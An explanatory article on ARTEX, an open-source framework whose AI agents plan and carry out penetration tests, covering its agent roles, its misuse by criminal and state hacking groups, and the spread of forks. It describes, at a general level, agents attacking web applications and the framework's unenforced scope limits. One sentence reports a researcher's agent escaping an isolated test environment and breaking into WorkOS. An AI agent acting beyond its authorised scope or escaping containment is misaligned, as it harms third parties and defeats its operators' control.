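# ARTEX: an AI penetration-testing framework and its use by state hackers

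## What is ARTEX, and what is it for?

ARTEX is a free, open-source program that uses artificial intelligence to carry out penetration tests. A penetration test is an attempt to break into a computer system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The operator gives ARTEX a target and a goal, and AI agents plan the attempt, carry it out and write up what they found. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 and withdrew it in October. By then, criminals had been using it for about two months.

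Government hackers use it too, according to Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX*, published on 25 November 2026. The company named six groups: Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon from China, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet from North Korea, and two it identifies only by number, Storm-0940 and Storm-3358. Microsoft says they use ARTEX to speed up work they already did, which includes surveying networks, exploiting flaws in web applications, and attacking credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens a system uses to check who is asking for access). It describes the groups as "integrating ARTEX into their tooling", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework to their arsenal*. This fairly modest claim places ARTEX among the groups' tools but leaves open how much of any one operation the software carried out.

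### Permission, scope and report

Companies commission penetration tests to find their security flaws before attackers do. *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) defines a penetration test as an authorised, simulated cyberattack. "Simulated" can mislead, because good testers really do break in, though they avoid doing harm.

Before a penetration test starts, the owner and the testers agree on which systems the testers may touch, and usually when and by what methods. They need to agree on this because a website may run on a rented server and send its payments through another firm, and the website's owner cannot give permission on behalf of the server's owner or the payment firm. The test ends with a report of what the testers found and how, so that the owner's staff can confirm and repair each problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North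 Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*, one of ARTEX's agents writes this kind of report, including steps for reproducing the results, which an attacker could also follow.

Without permission, the same actions are a crime. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, makes it an offence to knowingly gain unauthorised access to a computer, whatever the technique. In South Korea, police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, carried out mostly with ARTEX, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

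Winder's *The Weaponization of Pen-Testing Tools*, an article about an earlier generation of software, attributes the difference between a simulation and a real attack to intent. Permission is the better test because a third party can check whether the owner agreed. A stranger who breaks into a hospital's network to warn the hospital about a flaw means well but has still broken the law in most countries.

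So nobody can count attackers just by looking for the software. In November the internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 machines with an ARTEX console, the web page from which an operator controls one installation, open to the public internet. On 155 of them, roughly a tenth, Censys also found at least one other tool that is common in cyberattacks, though legitimate testers use some of those tools too. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* called the installations malicious, which is much more than these figures show.

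ARTEX does little to keep a test legitimate. The operator sets the scope, and ARTEX gives the agents rules and instructions about staying inside it. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, pointed out in November that the framework does not technically enforce those limits. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, whether the agents respect them depends on the configuration and the AI model behind them. A test could therefore stray onto somebody else's system by accident, and an operator can also deliberately name such a system as the target.

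### The stages of an intrusion

Testers and attackers go through much the same stages. In reconnaissance, they find out which systems the target has and what software runs on them. They gain first access by getting into one of those systems, perhaps with a stolen password or through a flaw in a website. They then try to gain privileges by taking control of an account that can change a system's settings or reach most of its data. From there they move to other systems on the same network (lateral movement). Finally, they copy data to a machine of their own (exfiltration). A tester normally stops after proving that they could reach the data.

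Real intrusions are messier, because attackers return to reconnaissance each time they reach a new machine, and some find the data they want on the first one. For more detailed analysis, researchers classify attackers' actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a much finer catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The *attack navigator* from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to the catalogue, and every one fitted an existing category. However, the catalogue had no entry for software that combines these actions and decides for itself what to do next. ARTEX is software of this kind, in which the individual steps are familiar and the agent that chooses among them is new.

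Accounts differ a little on how much of an attack ARTEX covers. Phillips reports that the FBI said criminals had used it to automate phases from reconnaissance through to exfiltration. But *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), published by Cisco's security arm, Talos, on the same day as the FBI's warning, 13 November, described autonomous lateral movement followed by data theft as the probable next development for such frameworks. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft listed lateral movement among the behaviours it had observed, according to @IT's Japanese summary, *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」*. Microsoft's list covers attacks that involved ARTEX, though, and an operator may have directed some of those steps by hand.

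### Model, agent and framework

"Language model" is one of three terms that recur in writing about ARTEX. It means an AI system that produces text and code, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. When asked about a weakness in a server, a model on its own returns a paragraph or a piece of code, which someone else then has to act on.

An agent is a language model with a goal and a set of tools. It acts, reads the result and chooses its next action, repeating this until it reaches the goal or runs out of attempts. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance on agents in May 2026. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* summarises their idea of an agent as something that can interpret information, make decisions and act on its own. A lawyers' briefing, Mondaq's *Agentic AI In Cybersecurity*, distinguishes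 systems that recommend an action from systems that execute it. Agents are suited to break-ins because each step of a break-in depends on what the previous one found.

ARTEX is a framework, meaning the software around AI models that gives agents their tasks, tools and shared records. It contains no model of its own, so the operator connects it to an outside one. According to Cisco Talos, one agent breaks the operator's objective into tasks, other agents carry them out with security tools, and the framework keeps a common record of what they find.

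Because the model is separate from the framework, an operator can make ARTEX more capable by connecting a better model when an AI company releases one, without anyone improving the framework itself. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) reports Microsoft's warning that, because ARTEX works with almost any language model, no single provider's safety controls limit what it does and no single company can see all of its activity.

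ARTEX is also open source, meaning its author published the code for anyone to read, copy and change. Forks, which are independent copies developed separately, stayed in circulation after Autumn-27 withdrew the original. The name now covers a family of closely related programs, so two operators who both say they run ARTEX may have somewhat different software.

Government agencies have begun to use a broader label, "agentic offensive frameworks". The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency applied it to ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI and others in an alert of 30 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. "Offensive" here refers to the attacking side of security work, including authorised attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* notes that these frameworks began as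 legitimate testing tools. The same software can therefore be called a "penetration-testing framework" for its stated purpose or an "agentic offensive framework" for what it can do.

### How it differs from a scanner

Security teams have long used vulnerability scanners, which run a fixed list of checks on every machine they can reach and report any matches. According to Shivam, ARTEX takes instructions in ordinary language and chooses its next step based on the results of earlier tests.

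Suppose a company has left a configuration file where anyone on the internet can read it. A scanner that checks for such files will report it and move on, and a person then has to read the report and follow it up. An agent can read the file itself, recognise that one line is a database password, and look for the database.

TechRadar reports that Autumn-27 had earlier written ScopeSentry, a platform that finds an organisation's systems and scans them for flaws, and that Censys described ARTEX as an "AI agent layer" on top of it. The scanning remains, but agents now interpret the results, less predictably than a fixed list would. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that in one campaign against cryptocurrency services, agents sometimes mistook a successful server reply for a successful theft, and the attacker earned nothing.

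Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that the difference changes who has reason to worry. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everybody else faced only generic automated scans. Agents are cheap enough to examine a small organisation's home-made applications and forgotten web addresses just as closely, so Roth concludes that being obscure or unusual no longer protects anyone.

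The FBI's observations support this. iAfrica reports that the bureau found ARTEX especially good at finding weaknesses in systems that get little attention, such as partner portals and employee apps. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has said that frameworks like ARTEX mostly exploit easy targets, such as default passwords and misconfigured systems. An ordinary scanner can find a fair number of those. This evidence suggests that agents do outperform scanners, but by less than Roth's argument implies.

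### Earlier testing tools that attackers adopted

Attackers were using penetration testers' tools long before AI agents existed. In 2003, the American security researcher HD Moore released Metasploit, a free, open-source collection of exploits, which are pieces of code that each take advantage of a particular flaw. It saved both testers and attackers from having to write their own exploits.

Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that testers use when simulating a real adversary, to control the machines they have reached after the first break-in. Winder cites research by Cisco Talos that found it in 66% of the ransomware attacks (in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment) the company handled in the summer of 2020. Ian Thornton-Trump, a specialist Winder interviewed, said it was popular because building comparable tools from scratch is very expensive and somebody else had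 already paid for the work. Attackers also benefited from the product's wide use by legitimate testers, because an attack could pass for a test.

The maker of Cobalt Strike tried to control who got it by vetting people who asked for a trial and putting tracking identifiers into licensed copies. Criminals still sold and shared cracked copies.

Autumn-27 gave ARTEX's code away, so there were no buyers to vet and no licence to crack. In that respect, it spread more like Metasploit than Cobalt Strike. ARTEX users also need to know less. Someone working with Metasploit or Cobalt Strike has to know which step to take next, whereas ARTEX's agents can choose it for them. The older tools are still in use, and in November Censys found Cobalt Strike and other programs on the same machines as ARTEX.

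### How hacker groups get their names

Microsoft names the groups it tracks after weather. For groups that it ties to a state, the second word gives the country, such as Typhoon for China and Sleet for North Korea. The first word only tells one group from another. Microsoft uses Storm and a number for groups that don't have a permanent name yet.

Microsoft's Storm numbers are provisional. Moonstone Sleet, a North Korean group, was called Storm-1789 until Microsoft settled on a name, according to Microsoft's *Cyberattacker techniques, tools, and infrastructure*. Crystal Typhoon, one of the six groups in the ARTEX report, was previously Storm-1849, according to Computertrends' *Nástroj pro penetrační testování slouží k útokům hackerů*.

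Microsoft may know where a group works even if it has given the group only a number. When several groups attacked its SharePoint software in 2025, Microsoft described Storm-2603 as based in China but distinguished it from two Chinese state actors that it had named, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon. Readers cannot tell the country from the number, though, and press accounts of Storm-3358 differ. Infosecurity Magazine links it to China. Infobae, following the technology news site The Register, places it in Cambodia and says its motive is money. Both accounts can be true, and neither establishes that the group works for a government.

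Other security companies have their own naming schemes, and their groups overlap with Microsoft's. Hive Pro's *FamousSparrow's Persistent Hold on Azerbaijani Oil & Gas* (2026) gives six other names for Salt Typhoon, including GhostEmperor, Earth Estries and Operator Panda. These names don't match exactly, because each company defines a group from the attacks it has seen itself. One company's group may include part of another's, or parts of two. ESET, the Slovak company that coined the name FamousSparrow, said in 2025 that it treats that group as distinct from Salt Typhoon, with only loose links between them.

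The same difficulty makes ARTEX's users hard to count. According to iAfrica, the American security company CrowdStrike says a group it calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries. CrowdStrike uses "Panda" for Chinese groups, but nobody can tell from the names alone whether Vapor Panda is one of the six groups on Microsoft's list or a seventh.

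## Who made ARTEX, and why did withdrawing it not stop its spread?

ARTEX's developer also goes by the alias Autumn-27. The developer's earlier program, ScopeSentry, is built for asset discovery, which means finding every machine and web address an organisation has on the internet, including any its staff have forgotten. It records domain names, IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on a network), the ports on which each machine accepts connections, and the addresses of web applications. According to TechRadar, ARTEX takes in the same records, so its agents can begin with a map of the target.

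Censys describes ScopeSentry as widely used, so Autumn-27 had an audience among people who do this kind of work before ARTEX existed. That may partly explain why so many of them copied ARTEX so quickly.

### From release to closure

Autumn-27 published ARTEX on 26 July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). Fu's *It's Going To Get A Lot Worse* (2026) notes that the interface was in Chinese. The FBI, Microsoft and TechRadar's earlier article on the Censys findings all date ARTEX's first appearance to July 2026. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* (2026) mistakenly puts it in the summer of 2025.

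Attackers began using ARTEX within weeks. Microsoft found that some had used it since August to search GitHub for passwords and keys that programmers had accidentally left in their code. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers began encountering it in late August while helping hacked organisations, and saw several groups using it.

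On 3 September ARTEX won a contest organised by Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company, against about 150 teams, according to the Swedish business site Realtid, citing the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. The newspaper also dates the last public version of ARTEX to 24 September.

An attack on South Korea's Kookmin Bank began three days after that version came out. The attacker was probably at work well before this final update, because Censys found that the attacker's server had been exposing its files since mid-August. The timing is therefore weak evidence that the new version made the attack possible.

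CrowdStrike published its report on the Korean attacks on 7 October. The next day Autumn-27 posted a short statement on GitHub, which the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao quotes in the original Chinese in *被用来网攻韩国银行后 中国开发者将ARTEX转为闭源* (2026). Autumn-27 wrote that ARTEX would become closed source because it had been misused, meaning that the developer would no longer publish the code, and that releases and maintenance would end. Autumn-27 also wrote that the project had begun for learning and research and was meant to help organisations test systems they had authority to test. The developer accepted no responsibility for unauthorised or unlawful use and strongly condemned it.

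Infosecurity Magazine (2026) and Help Net Security report that Autumn-27 also denied taking part in the attacks. But Goh, who covered the statement for Reuters, found that it did not explicitly address the Korean bank attacks, and the passages that Lianhe Zaobao quotes are about misuse in general. Disclaiming responsibility for how others use a program is slightly different from denying involvement. Nobody has published evidence that Autumn-27 was involved in the attacks.

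The disclaimer had no practical effect on what an operator could do, because copies already in circulation worked as before.

### Who Autumn-27 is

The Wall Street Journal identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. Later articles have tended to drop the attribution. Fu states the name as fact, and Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) credits the Journal but then uses the name in a sentence about what the FBI said. Phillips, describing the same FBI bulletin, calls the developer only Autumn-27. The name seems to rest on one newspaper's reporting, and neither the FBI nor the developer is known to have confirmed it.

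ARTEX's developer is easy to confuse with the suspect in the Korean bank attacks, because press reports describe both as Chinese and both came to public notice in the same week. CrowdStrike's suspect is someone who used ARTEX, probably a 26-year-old in Guangdong province. The Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the man denies involvement and says somebody stole his identity. None of these reports suggests that he wrote the software.

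Park Sang-won, who heads South Korea's Financial Security Institute, told Kyunghyang Shinmun that ARTEX's Chinese origin does not show who used it against the banks, because anyone in the world could download it.

### Why the copies survived

Autumn-27 could withdraw only the original repository. Forks on GitHub belong to other users' accounts, and GitHub has no control over copies that people download to their own machines.

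By the time of the closure, ARTEX had more than 12,000 forks, a figure that Freedom Bunker credits to researchers at the monitoring company Datadog. The figure is best read as a measure of how many copies Autumn-27 would have had to remove, which was plainly impossible by October. It does not show how many people used ARTEX, let alone how many used it for attacks, because programmers often fork a project just to keep it or read it later, and many never run it. It also leaves out everyone who downloaded the code without forking it.

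ARTEX also did not depend on anything that Autumn-27 ran. Operators install it on their own servers, as UA.News' *Over 800 exposed Artex systems found online* (2026) explains, and connect it to AI models from other companies. Autumn-27 therefore had no user accounts it could close to stop them.

The copies soon began to differ from the original. Google's researchers found archives, translations and renamed versions, such as ScopeWeaver. TechRadar mentions another clone, AntiFox, which attackers used to steal login details and get into victims' Amazon cloud accounts. According to the FBI, people have kept updating their forks as well as uploading them. Attackers therefore still have maintained versions to use after the end of official maintenance, and other programmers can add features or remove restrictions without Autumn-27's agreement.

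Infrawatch, a cybersecurity company, counted more than 130 variants by 24 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine. There were far more forks than that, probably because most forks are unchanged copies, while a variant presumably differs from the original. According to UA.News's summary, the technology site TechCrunch found dozens of copies of the code still on code-sharing sites, while TechRadar writes of "thousands" of archived copies, translations and rebrands. These figures are hard to reconcile without knowing what each writer counted as a separate copy, but the sources agree that the code remained easy to find.

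Some experts told the broadcaster TRT World in October that closing the project would make ARTEX harder for new users to get but would not affect copies that people already had, according to Realtid. They were right about existing copies, but the closure does not seem to have stopped new users. CrowdStrike says that Vapor Panda, the Chinese group that targeted more than 200 organisations, began using ARTEX on 17 October, nine days after the closure. The group may have downloaded ARTEX earlier, but the withdrawal did not deter it from using the tool.

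Infrawatch saw the number of ARTEX servers rise sharply in early November. Fu reports that the internet company Cloudflare said on 13 November that requests for AI hacking tools had grown more than tenfold since Autumn-27 removed the original, and that ARTEX and its copies made up 60% of such tools available online. Cloudflare counted requests, not attacks, and much of the increase may have come from researchers and curious readers.

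CrowdStrike had described a successful series of bank attacks only a day before the closure, and newspapers around the world then covered both the attacks and the software. That publicity would have drawn people to ARTEX whether or not the original was still online, so we can't conclude from these numbers that the closure caused the growth. But because adoption still grew, any slowing effect the closure had was too small to offset the publicity.

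Legitimate users kept their copies too. WorkOS, which provides login and account services to software developers, suffered a break-in when a researcher's ARTEX agent got out of an isolated test environment. Help Net Security reports that WorkOS has since started using ARTEX to check its own internet-facing systems. Removing every copy would also take the program away from companies like WorkOS.

Even if ARTEX had been removed completely, attackers would still have had alternatives, and some had already installed them. Censys found CyberStrikeAI, a similar framework, on 70 of the machines that ran ARTEX, and found others alongside it, including PentAGI and HexStrike AI.

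### ThreatBook and the paid edition

In November ThreatBook, a Beijing firm that sells information about cyber threats, claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling an edition called ARTEX Pro. Microsoft's report mentions the claim but does not link ThreatBook to the attacks, according to Help Net Security.

Freedom Bunker reports that, according to ThreatBook, ARTEX started as the personal project of one of the company's engineers. ThreatBook says it offers the paid edition, ARTEX Pro, only to business customers it has vetted. It also says that ARTEX Pro blocks unauthorised access and high-risk attacks, and that it does not keep customers' business data. Even if the blocking works, it does not prevent attacks with copies of the free version, which lacked this control. ThreatBook also sells an enterprise edition of CyberStrikeAI, according to @IT. Censys often found that framework on the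 same machines as ARTEX.

The relationship between ThreatBook and Autumn-27 is unclear. Autumn-27 seems to be the engineer in question, which fits the Wall Street Journal's description of Li as a cybersecurity engineer. But an employer does not normally own an employee's personal project unless a contract or the law gives it ownership, and the published accounts do not explain how ThreatBook came to own this one. They also do not establish whether the company knew about ARTEX before the bank attacks, or whether Autumn-27 works on the paid edition.

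Autumn-27 said in Chinese that there would be no further external releases of any version. The quoted passages of the statement mention neither ThreatBook nor a product for sale, but UA.News, following TechCrunch, describes the same change as a move to closed distribution for paying customers. Autumn-27 may have meant only that there would be no more public releases, or the plan to sell may have come later.

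By early November, Google's researchers were already listing a commercial version called "ARTEX PRO" among the copies in circulation, but it is unclear who made it. Help Net Security grouped it with rebranded versions and Infosecurity Magazine with community forks, and neither article mentioned ThreatBook. It may be ThreatBook's product, noticed before anyone had connected it to the company. It could also be someone else's copy, since anyone could have taken the free code, added "Pro" to the name and charged for it.

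ARTEX was free when attackers took it up in August and when the Korean banks were losing data in September. The break-in at the software company ConnectWise and Vapor Panda's campaign both took place in October, before Microsoft says ThreatBook began selling ARTEX Pro. The attacks that made ARTEX notorious therefore did not depend on a commercial supplier, and a sanction or export ban aimed at ARTEX Pro would not make the software used in them less available.

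### How many installations there are

Several companies have tried to measure how far ARTEX has spread. Their figures look inconsistent until one sees that they count different things.

| Who counted | What the figure measures | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog | Forks on GitHub by the time of the closure | More than 12,000 | Freedom Bunker |
| Censys, 5 November | Machines with a console open to the internet | 1,465 | Infosecurity Magazine |
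| Censys, 5 November | The same, without two blocks of identical hosting | About 815 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Check Point, 5 November | Systems that host ARTEX or once did | 2,557 | IT-Online |
| Check Point, 5 November | Systems that were live and open to the internet | 1,608 | IT-Online |
| Infrawatch, 24 November | Different versions of the software | More than 130 | Infosecurity Magazine |

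Only Censys's count of 1,465 and Check Point's count of 1,608 can fairly be compared. Both cover consoles that anyone on the internet could reach at about the same time, and they differ by roughly a tenth. Companies that scan the internet rarely get identical results, because they scan on different days and recognise a program by different signs. The two counts are close enough to say that about 1,500 consoles were exposed in early November.

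The FBI's figure of more than 1,600 is probably Check Point's count rather than a third measurement. The bureau credited it to unnamed researchers, and Shivam attributes the same number to Check Point.

Check Point's larger total, 2,557, includes 949 systems that had hosted ARTEX but were no longer live and publicly reachable. Operators may have shut them down, moved the console, or put it behind a firewall. The total is therefore not a count of installations in use, but it gives a better idea than the smaller one of how many had existed up to that point.

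About 650 of the 1,465 machines Censys counted, or 44%, were in two blocks of hosting with identical settings. One customer might have rented all the machines in a block, or a hosting business might have set them up from the same template for many customers. Censys treats the remaining 815 or so as distinct deployments. That figure, which is close to TechCrunch's headline number of more than 800, is the more cautious estimate of how many separate people or teams were running ARTEX. It is still inexact, because one operator can run several servers and a team can share one.

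It is even harder to say how many of the operators were criminals. Silas Cutler, the Censys researcher who did the work, said that authorised testers may be running some of the exposed consoles. The best-known clue is that 155 of the machines also had other attack tools on them. But Censys counts ScopeSentry among those tools, so an authorised tester who used both of Autumn-27's programs on one server could be among the 155. The other 1,310 machines could also belong to criminals, because ARTEX can attack a target without those tools.

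Two smaller findings are more suggestive of misuse. Censys found 32 machines with publicly accessible folders of tools for different stages of an attack, including implants, which are programs that maintain an intruder's access to a computer after the first break-in. Another 43 machines ran software for passing on or reselling access to AI models. Testers also use implants, sometimes to show what a patient intruder could do, but a professional would be unlikely to leave a client's test files in a public folder.

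Datadog also found hundreds of exposed consoles, many with Chinese-language interfaces and on servers in places such as Singapore and Hong Kong. This is weak evidence about who the operators are. ARTEX was released with a Chinese-language interface, so anyone who installed the original version would have one, and people can rent a server in Singapore from almost any country.

All these scans miss the consoles that operators keep private. ARTEX does not need to be reachable from the public internet, and Cutler could not explain why hundreds of installations were. A careful attacker would hide the console, and so would a well-run security team testing its own network. The exposed machines therefore probably over-represent careless operators of both kinds, and the hidden ones may not resemble them. The FBI says the true total is "likely significantly higher" than the number exposed, and Censys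 and Check Point agree that many installations are hidden, but none of the three has estimated the total.

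## How do ARTEX's agents divide the work of an intrusion?

The operator sets the scope and goal of a job in the ARTEX console, and the framework then divides the job among agents with different roles. Microsoft's report of 25 November gives the fullest published description of those roles. According to @IT's summary of the report, a "goals model" breaks the goal into smaller objectives, a planner chooses what to do next, workers do it, and a reporter writes up the results at the end.

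One agent could in principle do all of this, but dividing the work lets each agent handle a narrow question and read only what is relevant to it. It also lets several agents work at the same time.

### From a goal to objectives

The goals model is a language model that breaks the operator's goal into verifiable objectives, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An agent can tell when it has finished a task such as "find out whether a visitor without a password can read a customer's order", because it has either read an order or not. It has no such test for an instruction as vague as "see whether this company is secure". Verifiable objectives are also necessary for the planner to set priorities, since it can postpone work that doesn't serve an open objective.

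IT-Online reports 292 objectives and 230 findings in the campaign Check Point studied, which targeted cryptocurrency services. If each finding belonged to only one objective, at least 62 objectives produced no findings. It is unclear how many of the 292 the operator typed in and how many came from the goals model.

An objective's usefulness depends on what evidence counts as meeting it. The agents in that campaign that mistook server replies for thefts might have done better if their objective had named the balance to check.

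### The planner and the workers

The planner reads a record shared by all the agents, then issues what Microsoft calls "intents". An intent is a short instruction for one piece of work, such as finding which pages of a website require a password. Because the instruction is short, the worker presumably chooses the method.

A worker carries out the intent with ordinary security tools, reads their output and adds anything new to the shared record. ARTEX comes with tools for surveying networks, mapping web applications and attacking them, and Infosecurity Magazine notes that operators can add more. According to @IT, ARTEX mainly tests web applications and APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data.

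After each addition to the record, the planner reads the updated version, decides what to do next and issues new intents. The cycle continues until the agents reach the goal or hit a limit. Folha de Pernambuco's *O que é Artex* says the limits cover both time and execution. Some limit is necessary because the agents might never reach the goal on a well-protected website, and the operator usually has to pay for every request to a language model.

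Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* adds that the planner keeps an ordered to-do list and sends out a task only after the steps before it have succeeded. The article seems to take this from an unnamed technology commentator, so it deserves less weight than Microsoft's analysis, although the two agree on the main parts of the system. The ordered list is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's observation that ARTEX's agents work in parallel, unless tasks wait only for the steps they depend on. For example, a worker cannot try a password on a database until another worker has found the database, but it can examine a second website in the meantime.

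When the cycle ends, the reporter agent turns the record into a document. Infobae says the document lists each confirmed flaw. The agent also supplies a proof of concept for each one, a small demonstration that the flaw is real.

Shivam describes a console dashboard that shows the agents' activity, their findings and the network traffic. The cycle does not need a person to approve each step, but the operator can intervene from the dashboard to redirect it.

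### What the shared record contains

Microsoft calls the record a knowledge graph, which is a set of items with links between them, like a family tree. Black Engineer describes two graphs. The asset graph maps what the target owns, including its domain names, servers and services. The exploration graph logs each goal, each step the agents took and each weakness they found, and links every weakness to the assets it affects. @IT mentions only one graph, which holds both assets and findings. The two descriptions probably refer to the same record, because ARTEX keeps everything in one database and links the two graphs.

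If a worker finds a flaw in one website's login page, and the asset graph links that site to two others on the same server with the same login software, the planner can immediately send workers to check those two. With a plain list of findings, an agent would have to work out the connection each time it read the list.

Long jobs would be difficult without such a record because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Text outside the window has no effect on the model's next answer. The agents in the cryptocurrency campaign produced 400,791 messages, or nearly 1,400 for each objective. At even 50 words a message, that is about 20 million words. No planner could usefully reread all of that before every decision, and the operator would have to pay for each reading. A one-line entry such as "staff login: tested, no way in" replaces hundreds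 of those messages.

The record also lets agents use each other's results. A worker that finds a password can add it to the record and let the planner assign the next task, without working out which other worker could use it. If a worker crashes or its language model becomes unavailable, another can continue from the last entry.

The drawback is that mistakes spread between agents as easily as discoveries. If a worker misreads a reply and records a break-in that never happened, the planner will send other workers to build on it. An agent working alone can make the same error, but in ARTEX every later decision may draw on the false entry until some agent tests it again. According to accounts of Microsoft's report, ARTEX verifies weaknesses as well as exploiting them, but the accounts contain no details about how strict the verification is.

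### An invented example: testing a small firm's website

Imagine a furniture maker with eight employees that sells through its own website. The owner hires a tester to find out whether an outsider could read customers' orders. They agree that the tester may examine the website and anything else on the firm's server, but not the payment page, which belongs to another company. To avoid touching real customers' data, the tester opens two customer accounts under invented names, Ash and Birch, and places an order from each.

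The tester, acting as the operator, enters the scope and the goal. The goals model produces three objectives: to find out whether someone could read an order without logging in, while logged in as a different customer, or by getting into the staff area. The tester knows what the two invented orders contain, so they can be sure whether an agent has read one.

At the start, the record holds one web address and three open objectives. The planner has too little information to favour any one objective. It issues two intents, one to map the website's pages and one to find out what else is on the server.

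After the first round, the record lists a shop, separate login pages for customers and staff, and an old version of the shop that is still online. It also lists the payment page, marked as out of scope. Orders might be reachable in three places, so the planner sends a worker to each. One looks for orders in the old shop, one checks how the staff login protects its accounts, and one tries to open the page for Ash's order without logging in.

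Most of what the second round finds does not help an attacker. The old shop contains pictures and prices but no orders. The order page sends visitors to the customer login, and the worker could not read an order without logging in, which settles the first objective. The staff login requires a code from an employee's phone as well as a password, and locks an account after a few wrong attempts.

The planner therefore drops the staff login, because even a correct password would not be enough without the phone, and further attempts could lock out real employees. It returns to the order page, where one question is still open. The website checks whether a visitor has logged in, but the record does not show whether it also checks which customer the visitor is.

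In the third round, a worker logs in as Ash and requests Birch's order, and the website displays it. The worker records the weakness and links it to the order page. The planner then has a different worker repeat the test with the accounts swapped, in case the first result was a fluke, and the website displays Ash's order to Birch. The remaining objective is to get into the staff area, but the planner has no promising way to do this, and the job stops when it reaches its time limit.

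The reporter describes one confirmed weakness, which lets any logged-in customer read other customers' orders. It gives the steps for repeating the test with the two invented accounts and includes both orders as proof. The firm's web developer can follow those steps, repair the page, and then follow them again to check the repair.

The old shop and the staff login stay in the record, but the report may omit them if it covers only confirmed flaws. The owner would want to know that the staff login withstood a test, and about the abandoned shop, which is worth taking down even if it holds no orders today. A careful human tester would normally mention both, so a tester who uses ARTEX has reason to read the record as well as the report.

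### What parallel workers and feedback add

A fixed script could have done much of the first two rounds, including listing the pages, finding the old shop and detecting that the order page required a login. The third round is harder to script because it depended on what an order looked like on this website and on which questions the earlier checks had left open. A script can branch according to the result, but only for results that its programmer expected.

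Google regards this use of feedback as one of the main abilities that ARTEX shares with similar frameworks. Its report of 16 November, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), refers to "real-time execution feedback", as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, meaning that the agents see the result of each action as it happens and adjust their tactics. According to the report, the frameworks also use language models to write small pieces of attack code for a single use, whereas a script contains only the code its author wrote.

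An agent can use the reason for a failure to choose its next step. If a system rejects a password, the agent may need a different password. If the system accepts the password but refuses the request, the account lacks permission, so the agent needs a different account. A script that records both as "failed" loses that information. In one intrusion that Google investigated, ARTEX responded to errors by rewriting its code and running it differently, according to @IT.

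Parallel work saves time mainly when tasks don't depend on each other. If five websites each take ten minutes to examine, one worker needs fifty minutes and five workers need ten. But five ten-minute steps that must be done in order take fifty minutes however many workers are available. More workers therefore help most when a target has many separate systems or an operator has many targets, and least when there is a single long path to the data.

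A human attacker has to switch between tasks and stop to assess the results, while agents can continue through nights and weekends, according to Folha de Pernambuco. Infobae reports that Microsoft also found that when one agent breaks into a system, ARTEX immediately sends more agents to start on the next stage.

Agents working in parallel can also interfere with each other. In the intrusion that Google investigated, the victim's system logged 240 events during one sequence of actions, and some of the errors suggested that several agents with the same aim had overwritten each other's work. The shared record of what the agents have learned should make such conflicts less common. But unless it also shows what each agent is currently changing, agents can still disrupt each other's work even when each one's actions are sensible on their own.

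A fixed script also has an advantage over agents because it runs the same checks every time. An owner who repeats a scripted test next year can compare the two results directly. ARTEX's planner may follow a different path on each run, even against an unchanged website, so a weakness missing from the second report may still be there.

Seven months before Autumn-27 published ARTEX, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) described ARTEMIS, a framework that divides the work similarly. The researchers tested it alongside six existing AI agents and ten human professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS creates sub-agents as needed and writes their instructions as it goes. It also sorts the reported weaknesses automatically, which can remove false or trivial ones before a person sees them.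 The similarity does not show that Autumn-27 copied the idea, since teams of human testers divide their work in much the same way.

### Google's six agents and Microsoft's four roles

Google's first report on these frameworks, *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), came out on 30 October, almost four weeks before Microsoft's. According to @IT, Google's report describes six specialised agents that turn the operator's goals into instructions a computer can carry out. Microsoft describes four roles: the goals model, the planner, the worker and the reporter. @IT's article on Google's findings does not name the six agents, so it is impossible to match them one by one to Microsoft's roles.

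The most likely explanation seems to be that Google counted different kinds of worker separately, for example one for surveying a network and another for testing web pages. Shivam also writes of "specialised" agents that receive the smaller tasks, which suggests that the workers differ. Alternatively, Microsoft may have left out supporting agents that do not affect the main cycle, or the two companies may have examined different versions, since people were already changing their copies of ARTEX by late October.

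Either way, the number refers to kinds of agent. Microsoft observed that ARTEX sends in more agents after a success, so the number running at any moment can vary, and a busy installation could have many agents of the same kind.

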